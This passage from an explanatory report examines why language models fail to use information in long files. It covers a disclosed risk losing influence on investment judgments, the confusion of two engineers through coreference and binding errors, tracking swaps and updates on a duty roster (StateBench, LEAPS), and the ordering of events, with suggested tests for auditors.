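The experiments so far use questions that have a right answer. Many people who give a model a file want a judgment instead, such as whether to sell a company's shares. Such a judgment can't be checked against an answer key to find out whether the model ignored something. In *Reading Is Not Using*, Liu and Liu (2026) directly measured how much one paragraph affects such a judgment.

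They worked with the annual reports of twelve American companies. For each they wrote a paragraph that disclosed a specific risk, such as a loan condition that the company was close to breaching, and checked that it fitted the rest of the report. They also wrote five neutral paragraphs of the same length to put in its place. They condensed each company's material into a short filing, then lengthened the input from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens with accounting and legal prose that had nothing to do with the company. The influence of the risk paragraph at length ℓ is

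Use(ℓ) = Decision(T, ℓ) − the average of Decision(N₁, ℓ) to Decision(N₅, ℓ)

where T is the filing with the risk paragraph, N₁ to N₅ are the versions with neutral paragraphs, and Decision is the model's leaning towards selling, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the model leans 0.300 towards selling with the paragraph and 0.268 on average without it, the influence is 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points. Because the added prose is irrelevant, it gives the model no reason to change its view of the company.

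For the main model, Alibaba's 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, the risk paragraph's influence on the judgment was 3.2 points at 2,000 tokens, 0.5 at 8,000, 0.1 at 32,000 and 0.4 at 128,000. Liu and Liu also inserted irrelevant paragraphs for comparison, and from 32,000 tokens on, the risk paragraph had no more effect than those. Yet when they asked the model about the risk in a separate request, it gave the right amounts from the filing for all twelve companies at every length. The risk paragraph lost influence in a similar way in small models from Meta and Google.

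A shift of 3.2 points is small to begin with, so the researchers also wrote seven versions of each risk, from almost harmless to near default. Between the mildest version and the worst, the model's leaning towards selling rose by 23 points at 2,000 tokens but only 4 points at 128,000. The model still put two versions in the right order 79% of the time at the longer length, down from 93% at the shorter one. An investor would get recommendations that mostly lean the right way but barely distinguish an almost harmless risk from a near default.

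Tests on risks that companies had disclosed themselves gave a similar but less certain result. In twenty real filings, removing the disclosure from an excerpt of about 2,000 tokens moved a larger Qwen model's judgment by 3.7 points, with a margin of error that just includes zero. Removing it from the complete filing moved the judgment by 0.0 points, although the model could retrieve the disclosure in all twenty. The artificial filings are cleaner evidence because a complete real filing contains other facts, some of which may rightly outweigh the disclosure.

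To trace the paragraph's influence, Liu and Liu examined the main model's internal states. At the paragraph's own position, its content was as readable in a long input as in a short one. That content can reach the decision through attention, which draws directly on the paragraph, or through a fixed-size running summary that this kind of model updates as it reads. Replacing the running summary with one from a neutral filing removed about two-thirds of the paragraph's influence, even though the paragraph was still in the input. Blocking all attention to the paragraph removed 44–48%. The shares overlap because each route feeds the other.

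This helps explain why the model can answer a question about the risk without using the risk in its judgment. A question about the loan condition can direct the model's attention straight to the relevant paragraph. The question of whether to sell doesn't provide that cue, so the paragraph has to compete for attention with the rest of the input.

Asking a system to find a passage tests only its ability to search. The main model would have passed that test at every length, even where the passage had no measurable effect on its advice. A better test is to change the passage and see whether the model's judgment changes. The auditor can replace a risk with a neutral paragraph or make it much worse, then rerun the original request without mentioning the passage. For the pumping station, a model that rates how urgently the owner should inspect the other valves should give a higher rating when the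 report describes severe rather than slight corrosion.

### Restating the fact before the decision

Liu and Liu tried several ways of restoring the lost influence. The best was to ask the model what the filing said about the risk, then place its answer directly before the investment question, with the filing still in the input. The paragraph's influence then fell from 12.6 points at 2,000 tokens to 8.5 at 128,000, so 67% of it remained, compared with 12% without the restatement. A restatement written by the researchers worked about as well as the model's own. It also worked on twelve complete filings into which they had inserted the risk, raising the influence from roughly zero to 4.3 points.

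Copying the original paragraph word for word into the same place had almost no effect. The recitation remedy of Du and colleagues may have worked better because their model solved the problem without the long text, whereas here the whole filing stayed in the input. The restatement may have helped because it was short and structured or because it focused on one question, but the experiment does not separate the two.

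Replacing a long text with notes doesn't help if the notes omit the relevant facts. In another arrangement, the model summarised the filing section by section and decided from its notes. The paragraph then had no influence on the decision, even at 2,000 tokens, because the notes left it out for all twelve companies. The model had used its limited space for revenue, expenses and cash from the start of each section. Many systems handle long files in a similar way, so an auditor should check that the notes contain the facts that matter before examining how the model reasoned from them.

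Restating also has drawbacks. At 2,000 tokens, it made the paragraph about four times as influential as it was without restating. Nobody knows how much the paragraph should change the recommendation, so the larger shift may be an overreaction. The choice of what to restate also affects the result. Asking when the duty engineer changed would draw the model's attention to the handover before it wrote its summary, but only someone who already suspected a handover would think to ask.

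### Which effects shrink in stronger models

Length harms stronger models less. In tests by Du and colleagues, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still added the three numbers perfectly with 30,000 spaces between the facts and the question, though GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics. The problem now appears with longer inputs and harder tasks. Mythos 5's lower GraphWalks score on the longest lists fits this, although longer lists also contain more links that could mislead the model.

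The effect of position depends on the surrounding text. Zhang and colleagues tested four newer models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6. When the filler was 64,000 tokens of solved problems, three of the four did about as well with the target problem in the middle as at the end. With unsolved problems as filler, all four did worse in the middle, by 18 to 54 points. Unsolved filler may make it unclear which problem the model should answer, so the drop may reflect a weakness in the test as much as in the models.

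Similar text may even be more harmful to more capable models. When Liu and Liu replaced the unrelated prose with other companies' risk disclosures, the influence of the risk paragraph on Qwen3.8-Max, a commercial model, fell from 5.5 to 3.7 points at 2,000 tokens. At 8,000 tokens it was −4.3, which means the disclosed risk made the company look safer. The small Qwen model showed no such difference. The comparison covered only one commercial model and twelve companies, too few to establish a pattern.

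Stronger models also shorten their reasoning, but they often lose little accuracy. In tests by Rodionov and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote about 15% less after a passage of Shakespeare, losing 2.5 points on the mathematics problems and nothing on the science questions. In conversation, it cut its reasoning by 74% but lost less than a point. Its accuracy fell more, from 82.8% to 67.0%, when two mathematics problems were combined in one request. An auditor with several hard questions about a file would therefore do better to ask them separately.

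Stronger models also keep more of a disclosure's influence. In a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, the risk paragraph moved the judgment by 10.5 points at 2,000 tokens and 3.4 at 128,000. The smaller effect is about what the 9-billion-parameter model showed at 2,000 tokens. In Qwen3.8-Max, a commercial model, the paragraph raised the estimated chance of default by 6.1 points at 2,000 tokens and 3.2 at 128,000, but with only twelve companies, that decline could be chance. The model also kept 88% of its range between the mildest and the worst risk, so it would still clearly distinguish a minor problem from a looming default. More reasoning time did not restore the lost influence at 128,000 tokens, and at 2,000 tokens it cut the paragraph's effect from 5.5 points to below 2.

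## Why do models confuse who is who?

The pumping-station file has only five short documents, so its length can't explain why a model would merge Okafor and Lindt. To keep the two engineers apart, the model has to work out whom each expression refers to (coreference) and connect each person to the right facts (binding). A mistake in either can attribute one person's actions to another.

### Names, pronouns and titles

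Researchers call each expression that refers to someone or something a mention, and all the mentions of one person or thing a chain. In an example from *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (Novák, Konopík and colleagues, 2026), "Beethoven", "the German composer" and "he" form one chain. To resolve coreference, a program has to find the mentions and sort them into chains. It may wrongly split one person's mentions into several chains or merge several people's mentions into one, as the summary of the duty engineer does.

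Pronouns are often the easiest references to resolve because they usually refer to someone the text has just mentioned. Bourgois and Poibeau (2025), in *The Elephant in the Coreference Room*, annotated the characters in three full-length French novels. For 95% of pronouns, the previous mention of the same character was at most seven mentions back. For names and noun phrases, that limit rose to 270 mentions, and for the most extreme 1% the distance exceeded 1,700.

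Names help link mentions that are far apart because they tend to stay the same. Bourgois and Poibeau's program uses this. If it finds in several passages that "Sir Ralph Brown" and "Raphael" are the same man, it applies that finding to the whole novel. It also looks for signs that two names refer to different people. A phrase such as "Ralph and Mr. Delmare" must refer to two men, so the program will not merge them later.

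A job title can be as far from its previous mention as a name, but repeating it doesn't show that it refers to the same person. A program that treated "duty engineer" as a name would merge Okafor and Lindt, because the words match exactly. The logs never mention the two duty engineers together, so only the roster's dates show that the role passed from one to the other. Names can mislead too, as the merged biographies of namesakes in Chiang and Lee's study show, but coworkers share titles far more often than names.

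### Identity across documents

Within one document, a writer normally introduces a person before calling them "she" or "the engineer". *Streamlining Cross-Document Coreference Resolution* (2020) points out that separate documents have independent authors and no natural order, so different words may refer to the same thing, and similar words to different things. In an example sentence from *Cross-document Coreference Resolution over Predicted Mentions* (2021), thieves drove a car into a Paris jeweller's window. Another newspaper might call the same crime a raid, and a third might report a raid on a different jeweller.

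The number of possible links also grows much faster than the file. A file with n mentions has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 mentions make 4,950 pairs and 20,000 make about 200 million. Held, Iter and Jurafsky (2021) explain in *Focus on what matters* that programs therefore tend to group documents by topic and look for links only within each group, which misses any link between groups. In a large archive, the roster would probably end up with the staffing documents and the valve logs with the maintenance documents, so such a program would never compare them. A language model that reads the whole file at once avoids this problem, but one that relies on retrieval may still miss the roster.

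Training on one collection of documents may also prepare a model poorly for another. When Held and colleagues trained their program on several collections, its average score rose by 17.2 points.

### What happens to the scores in a whole book

The usual score for coreference, CoNLL F1, is the average of three measures. MUC counts correct links between mentions, B³ scores the chain around each mention, and CEAF compares whole chains with the correct ones. The three can score the same error very differently.

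Suppose a text mentions Okafor 100 times and Lindt 100 times, and a program's only mistake is to join the two chains of mentions. The merged chain needs 199 links, and 198 of them are right, so its precision under MUC is 99.5%. Under B³, each mention is in a chain of 200 mentions, only half of which refer to the same person, so precision is 50%. MUC, which scores links, therefore barely penalizes a mistake that would ruin a personnel investigation.

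Tests on whole books show a similar pattern. *BookCoref* (Martinelli, Bonomo and colleagues, 2025) tested dedicated coreference programs on *Animal Farm*, *Siddhartha* and *Pride and Prejudice*, first in pieces of 1,500 tokens and then as complete books. The table gives the results for two of these programs, Longdoc and Maverick, and for Bourgois and Poibeau's program.

| Program and text | Links (MUC) | Mentions (B³) | Whole chains (CEAF) | Average |
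|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bourgois and Poibeau, 2,000-token excerpts | 92 | 71 | 76 | 80 |
| Bourgois and Poibeau, whole novels | 97 | 52 | 46 | 65 |
| Longdoc, 1,500-token pieces | 91 | 75 | 66 | 77 |
| Longdoc, whole books | 94 | 62 | 45 | 67 |
| Maverick, 1,500-token pieces | 93 | 82 | 72 | 82 |
| Maverick, whole books | 94 | 55 | 33 | 61 |

On whole books, all three programs still get most links right, but they do much worse at grouping all the mentions of one character and keeping them separate from mentions of other characters. A high link score is therefore weak evidence for an auditor checking whether a summary has confused two people.

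The French figures compare excerpts with different novels, and the program received the correct mentions in advance. When it had to find the mentions itself, its average on the novels fell from 65 to 59. Bourgois and Poibeau also divided their texts into pieces of various lengths. The score fell as the pieces got longer, and much of the drop came at the shorter lengths, so the problem begins in texts much shorter than a book.

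A list of a book's characters helps considerably. Martinelli and colleagues built a procedure that links each explicit mention of a character to a name on such a list. A small language model then checks each link against the surrounding text. Next, a coreference program adds pronouns and descriptions within short stretches of the book, and the procedure joins the results for each name. It scored 80.5 on whole books, compared with 67.0 for the best program that worked without a list.

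The procedure could still miss a description when no name was nearby. In *Pride and Prejudice*, it failed to connect "his sister" to Georgiana Darcy until it searched a stretch of text ten times as long. A list of the pumping station's staff would have the same limitation, because the log entries contain only the title.

### General models and dedicated programs

The 2026 competition that Novák and colleagues organised covered 27 collections of text in 19 languages. The winning program, CorPipeEnsemble, combines seven copies of a model trained for coreference and scored 77.1. The best general language model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, scored 74.3 after a competitor, LatticeNLP, trained it further on the competition's data. The gap between the best dedicated program and the best language model was less than three points, down from 13 a year earlier.

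Another competitor gave Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 detailed instructions and a few worked examples, without further training. The model scored 46.2, below the organisers' simple baseline of 54.5. Haiku 4.5 is small and no longer current, so the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do much better.

The low score also partly reflects the task's conventions. Contestants had to mark the same expressions as the annotators, and Haiku found only 54% of them, compared with 87% for CorPipeEnsemble. It did especially badly in languages such as Spanish that often leave pronouns out, because the task requires marking the omitted pronouns too. On excerpts from English novels, Haiku scored 63.0 and CorPipeEnsemble 85.3. *IdentifyMe* (Manikantan, Tapaswi and colleagues, 2024) argues that the traditional formats and scores don't fully capture what language models understand about reference. Its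 test uses multiple-choice questions about whom an expression in a long story refers to, and leaves out the easy cases.

The results modestly support the idea that descriptions are harder than names. On chains that included a common noun, such as "engineer" or "letter", CorPipeEnsemble scored 73.7, compared with 79.2 on chains that included a name. Haiku scored 41.7 and 50.7. But when the organisers kept only mentions that were common nouns, or only those that were names, CorPipeEnsemble did about equally well on both. The difficulty may therefore lie more in connecting a description to a name, as the duty-engineer question requires, than in matching one description to another.

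The organisers also examined how well programs performed when a long stretch of text separated the first and last mentions of a person or thing. CorPipeEnsemble and LatticeNLP's model still performed well on documents with such long chains. A third competitor, UWB, had also trained Gemma 3 27B for most of its entries, but its score dropped by roughly 15 points on the documents with the longest chains. Performance therefore depends on both the underlying model and the system built around it.

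Even the programs that performed well seem to have lost track of people who disappear and return. In the Dutch novels used for testing, 95% of the correct chains of mentions spanned 4,183 words or fewer. That figure was only 502 words for LatticeNLP's model and 451 for CorPipeEnsemble, which suggests that both often broke long chains into shorter ones. LatticeNLP's model still had the highest score on these novels, at 77.4.

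UWB's model seems to have made the opposite mistake on French novels. Its chains spanned 9,370 words by the same measure, compared with 4,435 in the correct version. It also left only 341 mentions unconnected to any other, compared with the annotators' 843, so it probably joined many that didn't belong together. The direction of the error matters to an auditor because a split chain can hide the fact that one person did two things, while a merged chain can attribute one person's actions to another.

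People still seem better than programs at following references over long distances. *NovelCR* (Tong and Wang, 2025) reports a large gap between human readers and the best programs it tested on English and Chinese novels. The competition covered only single documents, and BookCoref tested only dedicated programs, so neither measures how well the strongest general models can tell people apart across a large file.

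### How a model connects a person to a fact

Coreference scores show how often a program confuses people, but not what happens inside a language model when it retrieves a fact about someone. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied this with sentences such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". They identified three mechanisms that a model uses to find the right partner:

- **Positional:** To answer "What does Ann love?", the model finds that Ann is in the second clause and retrieves the food from the second clause.
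- **Lexical:** When the model processed "pie", it stored information there that connects pie to Ann. It can then use "Ann" in the question to find the food with that connection.
- **Reflexive:** To answer "Who loves pie?", the model uses a pointer that leads directly to the word "Ann". It can't use the lexical mechanism here. Models process text from left to right, so when this one reached "Ann" it had not yet read "pie" and could not have stored the connection there.

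All the mechanisms lead to the same answer in an ordinary sentence, so the researchers had to create a case where they lead to different answers. They ran the model on two inputs. The first was "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" The second was "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" They then copied the activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, at the last token of the second input into the run on the first, just before the model retrieved its answer.

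| If the copied activations contain | The model answers the first input with |
|---|---|
| a position (the second clause) | jam |
| the person in the question (Ann) | ale |
| a pointer to the answer (pie) | pie |
| nothing that affects the answer | tea |

The answer "pie" might only mean that the researchers had copied a finished answer instead of a pointer. To check, they changed the food in the second input to cod, which did not appear in the first. The model did not answer "cod" when they copied the activations at the same layer as before, but it did when they copied them one layer later. The activations at the earlier layer must have contained a pointer that had no target in the first input.

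The researchers tested nine open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from Google's Gemma 2, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 families. They ran all nine models on two of the ten tasks, and two of the smaller models on all ten. The tasks used the same kind of sentence with different contents.

When the list had 20 clauses, the positional mechanism almost completely determined the answer for clauses at the beginning and end. For clauses in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model's answers. The model's accuracy on ordinary questions can be higher than 20%, because the lexical and reflexive mechanisms can also lead it to the right clause. Many of the answers that none of the three mechanisms predicted came from clauses close to the one that the position indicated.

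Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in a formula that gives each clause i a score:

Y(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_lex(l) · [i = l] + w_ref(r) · [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the clauses indicated by the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms, and each w is a weight learned from the model's behaviour. N is a bell curve centred on p, whose width σ depends on where p is in the list. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms therefore each favour a single clause, while the positional mechanism favours both p and its neighbours, especially when p is in the middle of the list.

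The formula's predictions had a similarity of about 0.95, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the Gemma model's answer probabilities. A version that used only the exact position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from giving every clause the same probability.

The researchers then put filler sentences between the clauses, up to 10,000 tokens in total. The lexical mechanism weakened, and the positional one became less precise. Position provided almost no information for the first half of the list, apart from the first clause. The researchers suggest that this could help explain why models have trouble using information in the middle of a long text.

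### What might have merged the two engineers

If the pumping station's roster had 20 lines, a model that relied on position might pick the name one line above or below the right one. That person would probably have worked the previous or next shift, so the mistake would look believable. Reordering the roster and asking again, as in the earlier test for position, could expose the mistake.

A shared title might also interfere with the lexical mechanism. In the experiments, each person and food appeared only once in the list, so the word in the question led to only one clause. "Duty engineer" appears in the log, the alarm log and the interview note, so it could lead to all three. The researchers did not test repeated labels, so this explanation is an inference from how the mechanism works.

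A model could also produce the false summary without making any binding error. It could correctly connect the title to the postponement, the alarm and the denial, but wrongly assume that the title refers to the same person each time. That would be a coreference error, which better binding would not prevent.

The experiments used small open models and templated sentences, so they do not establish which of these errors a frontier model would make. A larger model may rely on other mechanisms, and it can write out its reasoning, which gives it a chance to check the roster before answering. Outside researchers can't repeat the swaps on a commercial model unless the company gives them access to its activations.

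An auditor can still narrow down the cause without that access. In a copy of the file, the auditor replaces each "duty engineer" with the name of the person on duty that day, then asks the manager's question about Okafor and Lindt again. If the model now assigns the actions correctly, it probably went wrong originally when connecting the title to the roster. If it still mixes them up, it has trouble connecting named people to their actions. This test requires knowing who was on duty, so it is most useful for checking a system on a small file before trusting it with a large one.

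## Why do models lose track of facts that change?

A model may connect every name to the right fact and still be wrong about which facts are true at a given time. State tracking means working out the state of things after a series of changes. The pumping station's roster has only one change, the handover from Okafor to Lindt. Many real rosters change every week because people fall ill or trade shifts, and each change may arrive in a separate email. No single document then shows the current roster, so a reader has to start from the original and apply every change in order.

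In symbols, if q₀ is the starting state and m₁ to m_T are the changes, the task is to find

q_T = m_T( … m₂(m₁(q₀)) … )

How hard this is depends on the kind of change as well as the number of changes.

### Four kinds of change

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, a test with four levels of difficulty. The table gives a line of code and an invented line about the duty roster for each level.

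| Level | Code | Duty roster |
|---|---|---|
| A fact written once (r-trivial) | `let x = 4` | Okafor has Friday, and no later document changes this. |
| A fact overwritten (aperiodic) | `x = 2` | Lindt now has Friday. |
| A fact updated from its own old value (soluble) | `x = x + 5` | Okafor's shift moves two days later than it was. |
| Two holders swapped (general finite) | `(x, y) = (y, x)` | Whoever has Monday and whoever has Friday trade shifts. |

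The levels come from a theorem that Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes published in 1965. It shows that any system with a finite number of states breaks down into a few kinds of simple part, much as a whole number breaks down into primes. A fact written once stays fixed. When a fact is overwritten, only the last write counts. When a fact is updated from its old value, each change shifts it by some amount, like turning a dial by some number of notches. With swaps, the order of the changes also matters. Each level includes the easier ones, and swaps reach the hardest level only when at least five items can change places.

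### One missed swap

Suppose five engineers each have one day of the week, and four emails arrive in order, each swapping two days.

| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original roster | Okafor | Lindt | Marsh | Iqbal | Sato |
| Email 1: Monday and Tuesday swap | Lindt | Okafor | Marsh | Iqbal | Sato |
| Email 2: Tuesday and Thursday swap | Lindt | Iqbal | Marsh | Okafor | Sato |
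| Email 3: Thursday and Friday swap | Lindt | Iqbal | Marsh | Sato | Okafor |
| Email 4: Monday and Friday swap | Okafor | Iqbal | Marsh | Sato | Lindt |
| Final roster if the reader misses email 1 | Lindt | Iqbal | Marsh | Sato | Okafor |

Lindt has the Friday shift. The first email never mentions Friday, but a model that misses it will name Okafor. A search for "Friday" would return only emails 3 and 4, and applying those two to the original roster also gives Okafor. The evidence for a single shift can therefore include documents that mention neither the day nor the person who ends up with it.

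A model that misses one swap always gets exactly two of the five days wrong, so an auditor who spot-checks one day has a 60% chance of picking a correct one and passing the whole roster.

If the emails had overwritten the roster instead, with lines such as "Lindt now has Friday", the last email about Friday would give the answer, and missing an earlier one would not change it. StateBench measures this difference as sensitivity, the share of steps at which changing a value could change the final result. The median sensitivity of its problems is 0.08 at both of the easier levels, 0.76 for facts updated from their old value, and 0.75 for swaps.

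### What a fixed number of layers can do

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a fixed number of layers. A large open model may have 80 layers, and it uses the same 80 whether the roster has changed four times or four thousand. Within a layer, the model processes all the input tokens at once, so a step that needs the result of another step has to happen in a later layer.

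Theorists study this limit with circuits, which are idealised networks of simple gates. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. The number of gates can grow only moderately with the input's length. Each gate can take any number of inputs, and some gates output 1 when most of their inputs are 1. *Let Me Think!* (2025) explains that transformers with fixed depth and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC0, unless they write out intermediate steps. NC1 allows each gate only two inputs but lets the number of layers grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1.

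Gates that detect a majority can count, so circuits built with them can handle the third level. If every email moves Okafor's shift by some number of days, the order of the emails doesn't matter. A circuit can count how many emails move it by one day, how many by two and so on, then add up the moves and find the weekday. StateBench proves that an idealised transformer needs only eight layers for this kind of sum, however many changes there are.

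This shortcut doesn't work for swaps, because the same swaps in a different order can give a different roster. But one can still combine neighboring emails in pairs, each pair making one rearrangement, then combine those rearrangements in pairs, and so on. Four thousand emails take 12 rounds and eight thousand take 13, so the problem is in NC1. David Barrington showed in 1989 that tracking rearrangements of five items is as hard as any problem in NC1. If circuits with a fixed number of layers could track them at every length, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class.

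Researchers widely believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. *Ceiling of a Task* (September 2026) still states as an assumption that this problem is hard. The question may be settled soon. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, describes AI proofs of several limits on computation that had been out of reach for decades, though he does not list this one.

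The theory also concerns inputs of unlimited length. Even 64,000 swaps take only 16 rounds of pairing, and an 80-layer model might be able to do that many. But it would have to learn the pairing method in training, which isn't guaranteed.

Limited numerical precision can cause errors even on easier problems. To find the latest entry for Friday, attention has to favour a later entry over an earlier one, and the relative difference between neighbouring positions shrinks as the input grows. If the model computes with too few digits, it can detect that an entry occurred but can't always tell which came last. StateBench shows that, under one common set of assumptions about precision, transformers can solve some problems with overwritten facts at every input length, but not all of them.

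### Why written steps help

Each time a model writes a token, it runs through all its layers again, and its input includes everything it has written so far. A model that writes out the roster after every email therefore only has to apply one swap at a time to a roster it can read. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes proofs in this field as typically using the same idea, with the written tokens recording the current state and each new step updating it.

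The number of chain-of-thought steps a transformer can take affects which problems it can solve. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a number of steps proportional to the length of the input is enough to track rearrangements of five items. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) reports that a number that grows only with the logarithm of the input length adds little. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) finds that, between these two rates, even a small increase in the permitted number of steps lets transformers solve problems they otherwise could not.

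A short explanation may therefore omit steps needed to track a long series of swaps. Rodionov and colleagues found that irrelevant text shortens a model's reasoning, which makes such omissions more likely. Merrill and Sabharwal note that proofs of this kind show what a transformer could compute with written steps, but that training may not teach it to use those steps well.

### What StateBench found

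To compare the levels fairly, the researchers generated sequences that mixed swaps with overwriting, then made three easier versions of each sequence by replacing the swaps with other kinds of change. The number of variables and the positions of the changes stayed the same. The problems have up to 16 main variables and between 8 and 64,000 changes, and the researchers wrote each one in six text formats.

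The test covered four recent commercial models: Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. All four did well on facts written once and on overwritten facts. On the two harder levels, their accuracy fell to chance as inputs grew to between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Chance is close to zero because the models had to write out the final state instead of choosing from a list.

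The theory only partly explains this result. It puts the boundary between the third and fourth levels, but the models failed at both. Sensitivity fits the pattern better, because a single missed change is likely to alter the answer at either of these levels and unlikely to at the easier ones. Failures such as losing track of Okafor's shift would occur even if TC0 and NC1 were the same.

The researchers also trained small models from scratch on sequences of 8 to 256 changes, then tested them on longer ones. Transformers learned to track overwritten facts at the training lengths but became unreliable beyond them, and they never fully learned swaps. Gated DeltaNet, a design that updates a fixed-size memory as it reads, handled the first three levels perfectly even with 64,000 changes. On swaps, the better of two versions kept working up to about ten times the training length.

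A model with a suitable design still has to be trained to track changing facts. Without special training, two open Olmo models with 7 billion parameters each reached only about 90% on overwritten facts and did no better than chance on swaps at any length. One of the two combines attention with Gated DeltaNet layers.

The wording of the problem also mattered a lot. One format resembles RULER, an established long-document test, and hides "magic numbers" for various words among unrelated sentences. Another asks the model to enter and copy values in named spreadsheet cells. When each fact was written only once, small models scored almost perfectly in the first format and close to chance in the second, although the underlying sequence of changes was the same. The 7-billion-parameter models also handled longer sequences in the RULER format than in the spreadsheet format. A good score on a familiar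 benchmark may therefore be a poor guide to how a model will read a maintenance log, so an auditor should test the model on text that looks like the file being audited.

### Thirty models on longer histories

*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested more models, 30 in total, on longer inputs, from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens, though it tested the open models only up to 128,000. It used six state-tracking tasks and six tasks that require learning a pattern from many examples, such as a chess player's habits.

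The simplest state-tracking task is a game of balls under cups, with 100 tables that each have five cups and three balls. The text lists a series of swaps, and the model must then say where the balls are on one table. In a related task, the model tracks piles of coins as someone adds, removes and swaps them. A third task simulates a market in which traders place and cancel orders, and the model must work out what would happen to a new order.

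When the input grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, some models' scores fell by as much as 80%, while their ability to find a stated fact changed much less. The 80% figure covers pattern learning as well as state tracking. At 128,000 tokens, some open models had too little of their context window left for reasoning, which may explain part of the largest losses.

The commercial models' state-tracking scores diverged as the inputs grew. At 8,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored almost the same, about two standard deviations above the average for all models and lengths. At 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol was 1.3 standard deviations above that average, Opus 4.8 was 0.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash was 0.5. At 512,000 tokens, on the cups, coins and market tasks, the commercial models often did no better than a simple guess, such as assuming that no pile of coins had changed.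 Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the StateBench results suggest that the problem remains.

Swaps were also harder than additions in the coin task. When Yen and colleagues raised the share of swaps from 10% to 90%, scores on shorter inputs fell by as much as 50% across the four models they compared. Near 128,000 tokens, the models scored about 60% on both versions, worse than they would have by assuming that nothing had changed.

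The theory suggests giving models more room to write. Raising the reasoning limit of open models from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens sometimes improved their scores, but raising it again to 32,000 mostly did not. One Qwen model worked through the cup swaps one by one and ran out of space around swap 817. If each swap takes 15 tokens to describe, a 128,000-token input contains more than 8,000 swaps, far too many to copy out.

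Only about 85 of those swaps would involve the table in question, so a model that selected them first could have finished. This works because cups never move between tables. In the roster, any day can swap with any other, so selecting only the emails that mention Friday gives the wrong answer.

### Do real files need this?

One could object that few documents resemble a game of cups. An email that changes a roster usually names the new engineer, so the change is an overwrite, which the best models handle well. The tests also contain unusually many changes. StateBench's problems use roughly 12 to 27 tokens per change, so an input of 10,000 tokens contains about 400 to 800 changes. Few rosters change that often in a year, and a model that writes out its steps could probably track a dozen swaps.

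Facts whose new value must be worked out from the old one are much more common. A letter may postpone a deadline by another two weeks, or a stock record may list deliveries and withdrawals without giving a total. A busy warehouse could easily record thousands of such changes in a year, and with that many changes, the accuracy of all four commercial models fell to chance.

StateBench draws its evidence from real material from CruxEval, a collection of Python functions with known inputs and outputs. The functions' sensitivities cluster near both ends of the scale. In many functions almost every step could change the output, while in many others hardly any could. This is good evidence that real code often requires more than finding the latest value. It doesn't show how often code needs the hardest level, because swaps and facts updated from their old values have almost the same sensitivity.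 StateBench leaves open how common such problems are in other natural data.

Yen and colleagues built two tasks from the 2026 histories of public software projects such as Django and NumPy. In one, the model sees the original files and a series of commits (recorded changes to the code), and must reproduce a few lines as they stand after the last commit. In the other, the researchers swap the order of two consecutive commits that affect the same lines, and the model must find the pair. The 30 models averaged about 30% on each task across all lengths up to 128,000 tokens.

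Many of those models are small or old, so the average understates what current systems can do. The first task also requires copying several lines exactly, and a model can fail at that without losing track of the changes. But a commit mostly replaces old lines with new ones, much like an overwrite, so models can still make errors when most of the changes are of this easier kind. These tasks are a closer guide than the tasks with cups for someone auditing a contract with many amendments.

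A second objection is that a model doesn't have to track changes itself. It can write a short program that will apply ten thousand swaps without a mistake. Yen and colleagues told the models not to rely on code, in order to measure what the models could do unaided. The models' scores on the artificial tasks are therefore weak evidence of how an agent that can run code would perform on a well-structured log.

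Emails are harder for a program because someone first has to turn them into operations. "I'll take yours if you take mine" doesn't specify a day, and "let's switch back" depends on an earlier message. If the model misses email 1, the program will compute the wrong roster in the last row of the table. The same limit applies to systems in which a model extracts the events and an exact program applies them.

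An auditor can ask the model to write out the roster after every change, one row per change, with the email that caused the change beside it. The model then writes down the steps it needs according to the theory, and the auditor can check each row against the row above and a single email. The auditor also has to compare the list of changes with the file itself to catch any email the model missed.

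## Why do models get the order of events wrong?

The emails that swapped the five engineers' shifts arrived in order, so a reader only had to apply them one after another. In most files, the reader first has to work out the order of events. The pumping station's report mentions the failure first, so a model that followed the report's order would place the postponement in Lindt's time on duty.

### Event order and narration order

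Event order is the order in which things happened, and narration order is the order in which the text describes them. Readers assume that the two match unless something signals otherwise. In "the alarm sounded and the pump stopped", most people put the alarm first, though the sentence would also be true if the pump had stopped first. Writers signal an exception, such as a flashback, with words like "earlier" or with the past perfect, as in "the engineer had postponed the inspection".

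Relative dates such as "the week before" raise the same problem as "yesterday" in the report. A model that counted back from the date of the interview note instead of the date of the failure would arrive at 5 March, Lindt's first day on duty.

*Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can place each event with a calendar date on a timeline independently. A relative date places an event only through another event, so if the model gets one link wrong, it also misplaces every event that depends on that link.

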